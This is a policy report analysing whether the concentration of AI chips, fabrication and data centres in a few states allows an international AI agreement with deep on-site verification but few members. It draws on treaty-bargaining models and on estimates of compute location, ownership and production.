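# Whether the concentration of AI compute in a few states lets an agreement be deep without being broad

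## The argument and the terms it uses

An international agreement on advanced AI would bind governments to common rules on how they, and the companies in their territory, build or use the most capable systems. Proposals range from a ban on training models above a certain size to a requirement to announce large projects in advance. A government that gives something up to follow such rules will want to know that its rivals follow them too, and the method available today is on-site inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras so that nobody can move the chips to an undeclared site unseen. Remote checks built into the chips would make these visits unnecessary, but a well-resourced state could probably defeat the versions that current hardware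 allows.

Many governments would not let inspectors in. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) expects some actors to see verification as a threat to the security of their systems or as meddling in domestic affairs. Even a data centre's location or capacity can reveal strategically valuable information. As a result, few states may be willing to sign an agreement strict enough to trust.

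Some writers on AI governance think an AI agreement could largely avoid this problem. The advanced chips, the factories that make them and the data centres that use them are in a handful of countries, and on this view only those countries would have to allow inspections.

### Terms and units

*Depth* is how much an agreement demands of a party, which here mainly means how intrusive its verification is. A duty to let foreign inspectors open server racks is deeper than a promise to publish safety reports. *Breadth* is how many states join. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with 191 parties, is far broader than a pact between only the United States and China would be. The *depth-breadth tradeoff* is the claim that deeper agreements attract fewer states and that broader ones must be shallower. *Deep verification* means checks that reach inside facilities, such as resident inspectors, chip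 inventories or records of what the chips computed, so a satellite photograph of a data centre's roof does not qualify.

The remaining terms are units. A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and the size of a training effort is usually measured in total FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An *H100-equivalent* is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 processor, so a chip three times as fast counts as three. One H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in AI work, and sixteen of them cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

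A *compute threshold* is the amount of compute above which an agreement's rules apply. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Thresholds can also apply to hardware. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be housed in a monitored facility.

The two sorts of threshold are connected, because a limit on the size of unmonitored clusters also limits what anyone can train in secret within a useful time, provided that the clusters cannot work together. At half their rated speed, sixteen H100s would need about sixteen years to perform the operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, while ten thousand would need less than ten days.

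### How a frontier model is made

A chip designer, usually Nvidia or another American company, first designs a processor suited to the enormous number of multiplications that AI requires. A fabrication plant then prints the design onto silicon. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of these processors, and its plants depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market for this memory. A step that only one or a few firms can perform is a *chokepoint*, and this industry has several in a row.

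Data-centre operators install the chips by the thousand, link them with fast connections so that they work as a single machine, and supply the power and cooling. A developer carries out a training run on such a cluster. The model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. The chips process huge quantities of text and other data, and after each portion the training program adjusts the weights so that the model predicts slightly better. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors at this stage, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). More training usually follows, to make the model useful and to curb bad behaviour. The finished model is stored as a file. The largest downloadable models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a frontier model can run on a cluster of only a few processors once it has been trained.

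The contrast between the cluster and the file explains why so many proposals aim at *compute*, the processing power behind AI. Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but data and algorithms are easy to copy and skill is hard to measure. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made what became the standard case for targeting compute. Large clusters are detectable, because they occupy big buildings and draw a lot of power. Chips are excludable, because whoever holds one can keep others from using it, and two users cannot use the same capacity at the same time. Chips are also quantifiable, because one can count them and look up their speed. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that an observer who has found a data centre still does not know what its chips are computing. Learning that takes deep verification or reports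 that the observer trusts.

### Five premises

In this report, the *core states* are the few states that hold most frontier compute or an indispensable step in making it. All others are *outside states*, whether or not they sign. The argument runs as follows.

1. The activities to be restrained need very large amounts of compute.
2. That compute, and the industry that makes it, lies in a few core states.
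3. The core states can keep everyone else below the dangerous scale without inspecting them deeply.
4. The core states would accept deep verification of one another.
5. All this lasts as long as the agreement must.

Therefore, an agreement can be deep without being broad.

The argument needs all of its premises, and how it fails depends on which one is false. One premise is that dangerous projects need large amounts of compute, which gives inspectors something to look for. If such a project could fit in a small office, no realistic number of inspectors would be enough. Even supporters call the link between compute and danger loose. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report describes training compute as a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

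When AI compute is concentrated in a few states, inspectors know where to go. But concentration alone does not keep the chips there, so the argument also requires that these core states be able to deny chips to other countries. A country they can deny chips to does not need inspections, but any other country does, which brings back the tradeoff between depth and breadth.

The argument also assumes that the core states will agree to inspect each other, which no fact about the chip industry can establish. Concentration reduces the number of governments that must accept inspectors, but the United States and China are still among them, and they have the most to hide from each other. If they refuse, the agreement will be both narrow and shallow, which is worse than the tradeoff between breadth and depth predicts.

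The last premise is harder to satisfy the longer an agreement has to last. A two-year pause requires compute to stay concentrated for two more years, but Scher and colleagues have in mind a halt that could last for decades.

The most committed proponents work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation in Berkeley whose staff believe that building superintelligence under present conditions would probably kill everyone. In a post on partial adoption, its Technical Governance Team writes that many of the problems posed by countries outside an agreement are "moot if they simply don't have the chips". Scher and Thiergart, also at MIRI, say that centralising compute reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. The UN Scientific Advisory Board takes a similar view. It says verification would need "buy-in from a smaller number of players" because few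 companies have the means to develop frontier AI and one manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The Board's argument concerns companies as much as states, and a company's home government can refuse inspectors on its behalf.

Two papers give reasons to doubt the fifth premise. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the feasibility of twenty hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would most need are the least mature. On-chip metering, for example, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. He thinks chip-making may not stay concentrated much longer than that, if it stays concentrated that long at all. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) raises the separate worry that better algorithms may let developers reach dangerous capabilities with the compute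 that restrictions still allow them.

Barnett, who is at MIRI, shares much of this concern. He lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and grades each by how easily they could undo it. He grades states' refusal of international verification as reversible, and continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. If he is right, the core states could accept inspectors later, but they would have almost no way to make dangerous models need enormous clusters again.

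### Two readings of "few"

The conclusion that an agreement need not be broad can mean either that few states need to sign it or that few states need to be inspected deeply. Writers often conflate the two, although either can hold without the other. Nearly every country might sign an agreement under which only the owners of large clusters host resident inspectors. This would be a *tiered agreement*, one that places heavier duties and checks on some parties than on others. Or a small group of states might sign, inspect its own members, and refuse chips to everyone else.

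MIRI's own writings show how easily the claim that an agreement can start with few states is confused with the claim that it can stay that small. Scher and colleagues say that a halt, to be effective, "must extend to all countries", while the Technical Governance Team's post concludes that "partial adoption is not a deal-breaker". The two statements are compatible if a small membership is a way to begin, and the post does aim for adherence at least equal to that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. MIRI's case for few signatures is therefore provisional. A small membership works less well as a permanent arrangement, because states that never signed have no obligations under the agreement. They can go on improving algorithms, attract researchers from member states, or host work that a member wants to hide. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled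 Guarantees*, observe that most real policy goals will need some assurance that all relevant actors, everywhere, uphold the rules.

The claim about inspection is more modest and easier to defend, since signing an agreement is a much smaller commitment for a government than hosting a resident inspector. Whether it is true depends heavily on where the threshold lies. Clusters of a hundred thousand chips are rare, but one of just over 16 H100-equivalents costs about as much as a house in an expensive city, and universities and mid-sized firms in a great many countries could buy one. A threshold that low would require deep verification in far more than a handful of states. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) deliberately plans for a hard case of this kind. It assumes that developers will learn to train large models across scattered sites with little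 loss of efficiency, so that verification has to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

### A cap, a declaration and a rule on use

How much the premises have to carry varies with the rule that an agreement contains.

The argument is well grounded for a cap on training, such as the ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues, because the banned runs need large amounts of compute, at least for now. But verifying such a cap is very demanding. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks: confirming that declared uses of large-scale compute comply with the rules, and confirming that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or in *hidden capacity*, meaning facilities that no monitoring body knows about. If the cap is meant to prevent a catastrophe that a single model could cause,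 one successful run in one outside state defeats it. Control over outside states then has to be nearly perfect, and the core states have to accept very close inspection of one another.

A duty to declare large runs requires much less. Under a scheme that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the compute would check that notice before granting access. The premise about large compute is true here almost by definition, because the rule only concerns large runs. A missed run makes the record incomplete but does not destroy the agreement, so imperfect control over outside states is tolerable. But a rule this shallow may not need the concentration argument, since many states might sign it anyway. The rule's weak point is its compute threshold. Ansari reports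 that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months, which is a reason to raise a fixed threshold such as the EU's before it covers too many models. However, better algorithms allow capable models to be trained with less compute, which is a reason to lower it.

The argument applies least well to rules on how people use models. A few processors can run a model that took tens of thousands to train, so a ban on some dangerous use would have to reach owners of small clusters in outside states as well as core ones. The exception is very large-scale use. Baker and colleagues study only work that occupies thousands of chips for months, which includes mass deployment as well as training. Their example is a rule that developers must test whether a model can help with weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely.

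Long computation at the time of use makes the division even less clear. Developers can now make a model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem, and *Beyond Training* (2026) treats this as a way around training thresholds because it adds capability without adding training compute. Barnett answers in part that dangerous amounts of such computation may need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. *Beyond Training* is less optimistic because the compute needed for highly capable use also falls as algorithms improve.

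A cap on training can also turn into a rule on use, even if its drafters don't want it to. Barnett points out that once a developer has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, no state can prove to the others that it has deleted every copy. Governments would then have to police the small clusters that could run the model. The concentration argument is therefore strongest for a cap that states adopt before such a model exists.

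## When a wider treaty has to be a shallower one

The concentration argument offers a way around the tradeoff between depth and breadth, so it matters why a wider treaty would have to be shallower. Political scientists disagree about this, and much of the disagreement is about whether all members must accept the same terms.

### One level for every member

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) built the model that most later writers start from. They rank states by how much cooperation each wants, and let the members of a treaty vote on a single level that binds them all. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates the model with eleven states that pollute the same body of water. State one wants the strictest limit and state eleven the loosest. If all eleven join and decide by simple majority, they settle on state six's preferred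 limit, because states six to eleven would vote down anything stricter and states one to six anything looser. If only states one to five join, they settle on state three's limit for the same reason, and it is much stricter. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom assume a two-thirds majority, but Gilligan notes that this does not change the point.

Downs and his co-authors conclude that a treaty will go deeper if it starts with a few committed states and admits others as they become willing to cooperate. They credit this strategy with the deep integration of the European Union and of some environmental institutions. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) attributes the benefit to voting in sequence, which reduces how much each newcomer dilutes the treaty. The equivalent for AI would be a strict inspection agreement among the few governments that want one, with the rest joining over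 time. MIRI's plan similarly begins with partial adoption.

A deeper treaty does not always achieve more, however. Suppose that without a treaty, state one in the example discharges one unit a year, state two discharges two, and so on up to state eleven, for a total of 66 units. A ceiling of six units for all eleven states would cut the total by 15 units, to 51. A ceiling of three units for states one to five would be twice as strict but would cut the total by only 3 units, to 63, because the six heaviest polluters would not have joined.

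### Separate terms for each member

Gilligan argues that the tradeoff results from what he calls the identical-policy assumption, that all members set their policy at the same level. If each state can have its own limit, states one to five can keep their ceiling of three units whoever else joins. Loosening that ceiling would not attract state eleven, which wants to go on polluting but does not want its neighbours to pollute more. If each of the six heavier polluters then accepted a limit just two units below what it discharges now, the total would again be 51, and the five committed states would still have their stricter rule.

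His formal model works as follows. Each state *i* chooses a level of pollution *x*ᵢ. It has a preferred level *z*ᵢ for itself and would like every other state's level to be zero, so its payoff is

*U*ᵢ = −(*x*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)² − Σ *x*ⱼ² (summing over all other states *j*).

The first term is what a state loses by departing from what it would like to do, and the second is the harm it suffers from everyone else. A randomly chosen state proposes a list of members and a limit for each. If every invited state accepts, the treaty begins. If any refuses, there is no treaty that round, and another proposer is drawn at random. Members punish a cheat by returning to their old levels of pollution for a fixed period.

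The proposer offers each state just enough to make it sign and comply. It does best by inviting every state, since at worst it can let a reluctant one carry on as before. If the reluctant state makes any cut, the other members benefit, and the proposer can then ask more of them without driving them away. Gilligan works through an example with five states, four of which prefer a level of 1 for themselves while the fifth prefers 2.

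| | Proposer | Each of the three similar states | State five | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Treaty without state five | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 3.47 |
| Treaty with state five | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.18 |

Admitting state five, the heaviest polluter, makes the treaty much deeper for three similar original members and slightly easier for the proposer. Those three cut their pollution by almost nine-tenths, while state five cuts its own by a third. State five gets more generous terms because it was better off than the three were without a treaty, so it needs a better offer to sign.

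Some agreements must set the same terms for every member. A monetary union has one money supply, and Gilligan accepts that it faces a real tradeoff between breadth and depth. European governments, for example, discussed letting a "hard core" go ahead with the single currency while others waited. An inspection agreement can set different terms for each member, so one country can host resident inspectors while another only files an annual declaration.

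Stone and colleagues doubt that governments would negotiate a separate quota for each country, because doing so is slow and inefficient. Most agreements instead use general rules, such as a formula for contributions to the United Nations or proportional cuts in tariffs. In their model, a leading state asks every member for the same effort, and the tradeoff between depth and breadth returns. A small state's own contribution makes little difference to what it receives, so small states are the first to drop out as the leader demands more. They concede that country-specific quotas could bring every state into the agreement, but they consider that outcome unrealistic.

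A duty based on compute avoids much of their objection. A rule such as "any cluster above a certain size must admit inspectors" applies to every country but weighs heavily on a few and hardly at all on most. If governments can agree on the threshold, they can have different duties under a single rule without negotiating a quota for each country.

Special terms could still be necessary for the states with the most to lose. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, Thompson and Verdier argue that a founder offering every state the same deal must make it attractive enough for the most reluctant one, and so gives all the others more than they need to join. Separate deals avoid this but require far more negotiation, since a hundred countries form 4,950 pairs. Thompson and Verdier expect the founder to combine a shallow common treaty with separate deals for states that find compliance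 burdensome, and to leave out those that would need too many concessions to join. Concentration makes the separate deals more practical, because five core states form only ten pairs. But an AI agreement can't leave out the states that need the most concessions, because those are likely to be the core states themselves.

In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) compared 211 global environmental treaties. They found that treaties with specific targets had about 30% fewer ratifications, but that provisions for monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect. They caution that many of these provisions may be nominal and that the hardest problems may never reach a treaty, so the second finding is weak evidence that states would tolerate inspectors inside their data centres.

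### What concentration could change

Gilligan adds that a treaty need only include the states relevant to the problem, and this bears directly on AI. A treaty to clean up the Black Sea need not include countries without a coast on it. Even a treaty to protect the ozone layer, which covers the whole planet, could leave out the many states that use negligible amounts of the harmful chemicals.

In Gilligan's terms, concentrated compute could either make most states irrelevant to the bargain or justify unequal duties among those that sign.

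The Black Sea is an imperfect comparison because its coastline is fixed, whereas a country without a large data centre this year may have one in three years. For an agreement meant to last a decade, the relevant states are all those that could obtain enough compute in that time. That list is short only if someone keeps other states from obtaining it.

The example of the eleven states can also show how much unequal duties would achieve. The policy is now the depth of inspection, on a scale from 1 (an annual declaration) to 11 (resident inspectors with access to records of what the chips computed). State one would accept any level up to 11, state two any level up to 10, and so on down to state eleven, which would accept only level 1. Outvoting the reluctant states does not help, because a government that loses the vote can refuse to sign. If all eleven are to sign a common standard, it therefore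 has to be level 1.

Suppose two rival states own nearly all the large clusters. Only these two need deep verification, and the other nine can file declarations. Neither rival will accept deeper inspection than the other does, so the identical-policy assumption still holds between them. If they are states two and four, they can agree on level 8, but states two and nine can agree only on level 3. If one of them is state eleven, they can agree only on level 1, which is no deeper than a treaty among all eleven.

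A common standard can be only as deep as the most reluctant state that has to meet it will accept. The concentration argument is right that leaving states out can never make the standard shallower. But it allows a deeper standard only if the most reluctant state is among those left out. Concentration of compute does not ensure this. The most reluctant state may well be one with many advanced data centres, because it has more to hide than a country with none.

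Gilligan's payoff formula reveals a second difficulty, which concerns who pays for the inspections and who benefits. Let *x*ᵢ now stand for secrecy, meaning the share of its computing that a state keeps from inspectors. Each state would prefer complete secrecy for itself (*x* = 1) and none for the others. A state's secrecy worries the others only to the extent that it has compute, so each state's secrecy should count in proportion to its share *w* of the world's total:

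*U*ᵢ = −(*x*ᵢ − 1)² − Σ *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ².

Suppose the two core states have 45% of the compute each and the other nine divide the remaining 10% equally. The eleven states' combined payoff is then highest when their levels of secrecy are *x*ᵢ = 1/(1 + 10*w*ᵢ), which is 0.18 for each core state and 0.90 for each of the others. The best agreement for the group is therefore steeply tiered, with the core states opening more than four-fifths of their computing to inspectors and the rest opening a tenth.

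But the two core states would reject this agreement, because each would lose 0.67 by giving up its own secrecy and gain only 0.45 from the openness of the others. Each of the nine other states would lose 0.01 and gain 0.89. If the core states bargained alone and considered only their own payoffs, each would choose a secrecy level of 0.69, opening less than a third of its computing.

The exact figures depend on how much states fear one another compared with how much they value secrecy. If they feared one another much more, the core states would accept the deeper agreement. Even then, a bargain between the two core states alone would be shallower than the one that is best for all eleven, because the other nine benefit from the inspections but have no say in them. In Gilligan's five-state example, the state with the most to give up gets a lighter requirement as compensation, which is why state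 five makes a cut of only a third. An AI agreement cannot compensate the core states with lighter inspection without losing the depth it needs. It would have to offer them something else, and outside states might be able to contribute to that, in which case a broad agreement could be deeper than a narrow one.

### States that gain by staying out

Gilligan's results depend on the treaty not starting until every invited state has accepted, a rule that few real treaties have. In his example, state five has a payoff of −0.74 inside the treaty and −0.55 outside it. It signs only because a refusal would hold up the treaty for everyone. Without that rule, it would do better to *free-ride*, benefiting from the others' cuts without making any itself. Gilligan acknowledges that relying on this rule is a limitation of the model.

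Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, treats free-riding as the central problem. No third party can enforce an agreement between sovereign states, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its members do better by staying and complying than by leaving or cheating. He studies this in two models, one of which treats cooperation as an indefinitely repeated game. In both, when many countries share an environmental resource, an agreement can achieve little more than the countries would without one.

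Reducing free-riding is one of the better theoretical reasons to want few relevant states. A country that leaves an agreement among a hundred can hope that the other ninety-nine will carry on, but a country that leaves an agreement between two knows that the other will probably stop complying as well, so it has little to free-ride on.

If the core states' restraint makes a catastrophe less likely, it does so for everyone, including outside states that refused to sign. The core states cannot limit this benefit to members. Trade agreements have less of this problem, because a country can charge low tariffs on goods from members and high tariffs on goods from everyone else.

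The usual remedy is to tie membership to a benefit that members can withhold. In the model by Stone and colleagues, free-riding disappears once members spend resources to exclude non-contributors from what they produce, and a leading state prefers this arrangement if exclusion takes few enough resources. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance. Trade restrictions could do this, but he warns that restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. For AI, the obvious benefit to withhold is access to advanced chips. A government that wants chips would have a reason to join even if it cared little about the treaty's restraints.

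### When one defector is enough

Another finding by Stone and colleagues seems to support the concentration argument. They simulated worlds in which the potential contributors had the same total wealth, divided either among eighteen states, most of them small, or more evenly among ten. The agreement was deeper with ten states. The leading state could demand 2.6 to 2.8 times as much effort from its partners because it no longer had to make allowances for very small ones.

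However, their model adds up what each state contributes. If a small state stays out, the total falls a little and the members still receive most of the benefit. Many problems in the treaty literature work this way, including the pollution in the eleven-state example, where the harm depends on total discharges.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that some goods depend on the smallest contribution. He imagined a low-lying island where each resident maintains the sea wall along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in where the wall is lowest, so building it higher elsewhere adds no protection. The wall is a *weakest-link good*, meaning that the amount of protection is the minimum of the contributions rather than their sum, as it would be in a total-effort problem.

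The harm an agreement is meant to prevent determines which of the two descriptions fits AI. Total effort matters most if the aim is to slow competition between developers or reduce the number of accidents. If the states responsible for nine-tenths of large training runs slow down, they achieve much of what they wanted, and a few holdouts do limited damage. But a single training run can defeat a cap meant to prevent a catastrophe, such as MIRI's, so the protection is only as good as the restraint of the least careful state capable of such a run.

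The incentive to free-ride also changes. A government that believes a certain kind of model would kill everyone has nothing to gain by training it, whatever other governments do. It does not need a treaty to hold it back, although it may need proof that others are holding back too. The more dangerous government is one that doubts the risk, or expects to control the model and gain a lasting advantage from it. Such a government has more reason to defect when others hold back, because it then has no competition. Whether a cap can enforce itself therefore depends largely on what governments believe about the danger. Gilligan and Stone et al. both take these beliefs as given in their models.

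A small membership solves a weakest-link problem only if the states outside it are unable to defect. If ten outside states could each complete a banned training run, and each independently had a 2% chance of doing so in any given year, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18% a year, and 87% over ten years. Inspections among the core states would not change these figures. Reducing the number of capable outside states from ten to one would lower the risk from outside states to 2% a year and 18% over the decade, and that risk would disappear only if none were capable.

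Gilligan's test of relevance therefore needs a different measure for a cap on training. He could leave a country out of an ozone treaty because its share of world consumption was negligible, but a country is relevant to a training cap if it has enough compute for one dangerous run, however small its share of the world total. A thousand H100s running at half their rated speed would perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, in a little over three weeks. They would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices and make up one per cent of a cluster of a hundred thousand.

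A run of that size is not necessarily dangerous. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute and caused no catastrophe, so the draft cap has some margin. Nobody knows how large that margin is, but it affects how many states a cap has to reach. If a dangerous run needs a hundred thousand chips, few countries are relevant and a small agreement might cover them all. If a few thousand are enough, the core states must either keep such clusters out of many countries or persuade those countries to accept inspectors.

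## How concentrated frontier compute is, and in whose hands

An agreement has to include the governments with power over the chips a dangerous training run would use, whether that is a few thousand or a hundred thousand, and several governments can have power over the same chip. A data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor, for example, may belong to a company with American investors, serve Chinese tenants, and contain processors that an American firm designed and a Taiwanese one made. So the claim that AI compute is concentrated in a handful of countries could refer to the countries where data centres stand, those whose companies own the chips, those that make the chips, or those that can legally stop a shipment. The United States ranks at or near the top by each of these measures, but the other leading countries differ.

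Most of the public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that uses company accounts, customs records and satellite images. They are estimates, because neither governments nor companies publish a full count.

### Where the data centres stand

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including the chips China makes itself), and the remaining 18% or so in all other countries. These shares are from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch derived them from customs records and production data and released them in October 2026. According to Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's data, the figures run to June 2026, and the United States took 78% of the compute supplied in the first half of that year. If developers put the newest chips in their largest clusters, the American share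 of frontier compute is higher than 72%.

Customs records are reliable only if shippers declare their goods accurately. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Another way to locate compute is to identify individual data centers. According to its methodology, Epoch AI finds candidate sites through news reports, company announcements and other databases, then uses satellite images, permits and company disclosures to estimate each site's power and computing capacity. The latest edition of its *AI Data Centers* covers 99 sites, and the five with the most compute are all American. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (the former xAI), has the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s. Oracle's campus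 for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, has about a million, and sites owned by Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have around 800,000 each.

Together these five sites have about 4.9 million H100-equivalents. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in November 2026, estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1.2 million H100-equivalents abroad, and that this is a third of the compute they can use to train the most advanced models. That would put their total at about 3.6 million, less than the five sites have. The individual Chinese sites that Epoch AI has measured are small by American standards. Its overview page *AI data centers* puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

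The site data have large gaps. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the 86 sites then in its explorer covered 44% of global AI compute. Coverage of China is probably the worst. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who charted Epoch's figures on computing clusters up to July 2025, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and so little information is public. A short list of big Chinese sites is therefore weak evidence that few exist. The customs-based estimate also puts China far behind, and it is better evidence because it does not depend on locating the sites.

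Neither method clearly shows which country comes third, and it need not be a rich country with a long history in computing. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that Britain, Germany and Japan, all traditional supercomputing powers, now play marginal roles. A slightly earlier edition of Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* ranked the Nusajaya campus in Johor, Malaysia, fifth by power among its 96 sites, at 473 megawatts. The four sites above it were American, so it was the largest known AI data centre outside the United States.

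Pilz and colleagues also warn that a machine's location does not show who uses it, since many systems are available remotely through cloud services. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent roughly a fifth of their compute abroad. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, put the share at about 24% for the end of the year, with three-quarters of the foreign data centres in South-East Asia, as the Brazilian news site iG reported in *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026). The most important example is Johor, where three sites account for about 94% of the compute that Epoch tracks at foreign sites linked to Chinese tenants. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam.

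Both estimates rely heavily on inference, because cloud companies rarely name their customers. ChinaTalk identifies the main tenant of DayOne, which operates the two largest Johor sites, from a statement that 69% of DayOne's revenue comes from a technology company with a leading short-video platform. That company is very likely ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Even a rough figure of a fifth matters for an agreement between the United States and China, because inspectors with access to every data centre in both countries would still miss about a fifth of the compute that Chinese companies use, and about a third of what those companies could use for frontier training.

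### Whose companies own the chips

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google alone holds roughly a quarter, according to Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

Epoch AI divides each chip vendor's sales among its customers. Nvidia, for example, has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among the big American firms, then checks the result against what those firms say they spent. The published figures are the medians of simulations that allow for errors in both the sales and the customers' shares.

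The remaining 29% is harder to assign to countries. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) breaks down the same data by number of chips. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to named American companies and attributed 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller firms or to owners Epoch could not identify. The American and Chinese chips add up to 83% of the total. The two countries would reach 90% if their companies owned two-fifths of the unassigned chips. That is plausible because many smaller cloud companies are American, but nobody has shown it.

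The Chinese figure is the least reliable. In the ownership data, China has between 5% and 6% of the world's chips. In the customs data, it has 18% by number but less than 10% by computing power, because its chips are slower on average. The ownership data leave out smuggled chips, which explains part of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median to the ownership count would raise China's share to only about 8 or 9%, so most of the gap probably comes from different dates and definitions of an AI chip.

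ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two estimates of China's total compute. One is based on the chips that China could have obtained, and the other on the compute that Chinese models would need. Both came to roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips rented abroad, but ChinaTalk is confident of that number only to within an order of magnitude. A government would need a far better baseline to decide whether to trust a Chinese declaration of compute.

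The company that owns the chips may also not be the one using them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they train on and rent the rest from cloud companies. Several developers can share one site. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2. An inspector would need the owner to grant access to such a site, but the secrets inside would belong to the owner's customers.

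Not all of this compute is frontier compute. Epoch AI estimates that most AI chips are not used for the leading developers' work. Google and Meta, for example, use large numbers of them to choose advertisements and recommend videos. The 71% therefore covers all AI compute and does not measure the share of compute that trains frontier models.

The two-state view does best on that question. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg added up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch's database of notable models, by the country of their developers. In his August 2026 update, the United States and China account for nearly all of it. The total covers only announced models whose compute Epoch could estimate, so it would miss a secret project. It also reflects how developers have used their chips, whereas a cap on training has to consider how owners could use them, since a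 cluster that recommends videos now could be training a model a month later.

### Who makes the chips

Production is more concentrated than either location or ownership, but in different countries.

American companies dominate chip design. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's processors provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. Epoch estimates that Huawei, China's main designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

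Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and also dominates *advanced packaging*, the step that joins a processor and its memory closely enough for data to pass between them at very high speed. Koopmanschap and Barten say that TSMC's packaging process has no current alternative at comparable scale or yield (the proportion of chips that work). Packaging is also a chokepoint, because a processor is of little use for frontier AI until its memory is attached. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* therefore tracks packaging separately from the silicon.

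Two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean and the third is American, so neither country could stop the supply alone. If South Korea refused to cooperate with an agreement, two of the three producers would be outside it.

ASML's monopoly on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines gives the Dutch government a slower kind of control. Withholding new machines would prevent a country from building a new advanced chip factory, but a factory that was already equipped could keep making chips for as long as it could maintain the machines.

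Japan has none of these four chokepoints, but it and the Netherlands are China's main foreign sources of critical chipmaking machines, according to the Nikkei Asia analysis *China Loads Up On US Chip Tools Via Southeast Asia*. American companies also remain a vital source of advanced tools, although direct US shipments to China were only about $2 billion in 2025. Singapore shipped $5.7 billion of equipment to China, and Malaysia shipped $3.4 billion. As with data centres, the country that exports the machines can differ from the home country of the company that supplies them.

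The number of these states an agreement needs depends on its goal. Every frontier chip has to pass through every step, so one state that controls a whole step can stop production. Placing inspectors in TSMC's factories and packaging plants might be enough to count new chips, but this would require the consent of Taiwan and any other country where TSMC does this work. Koopmanschap and Barten propose following each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data centre.

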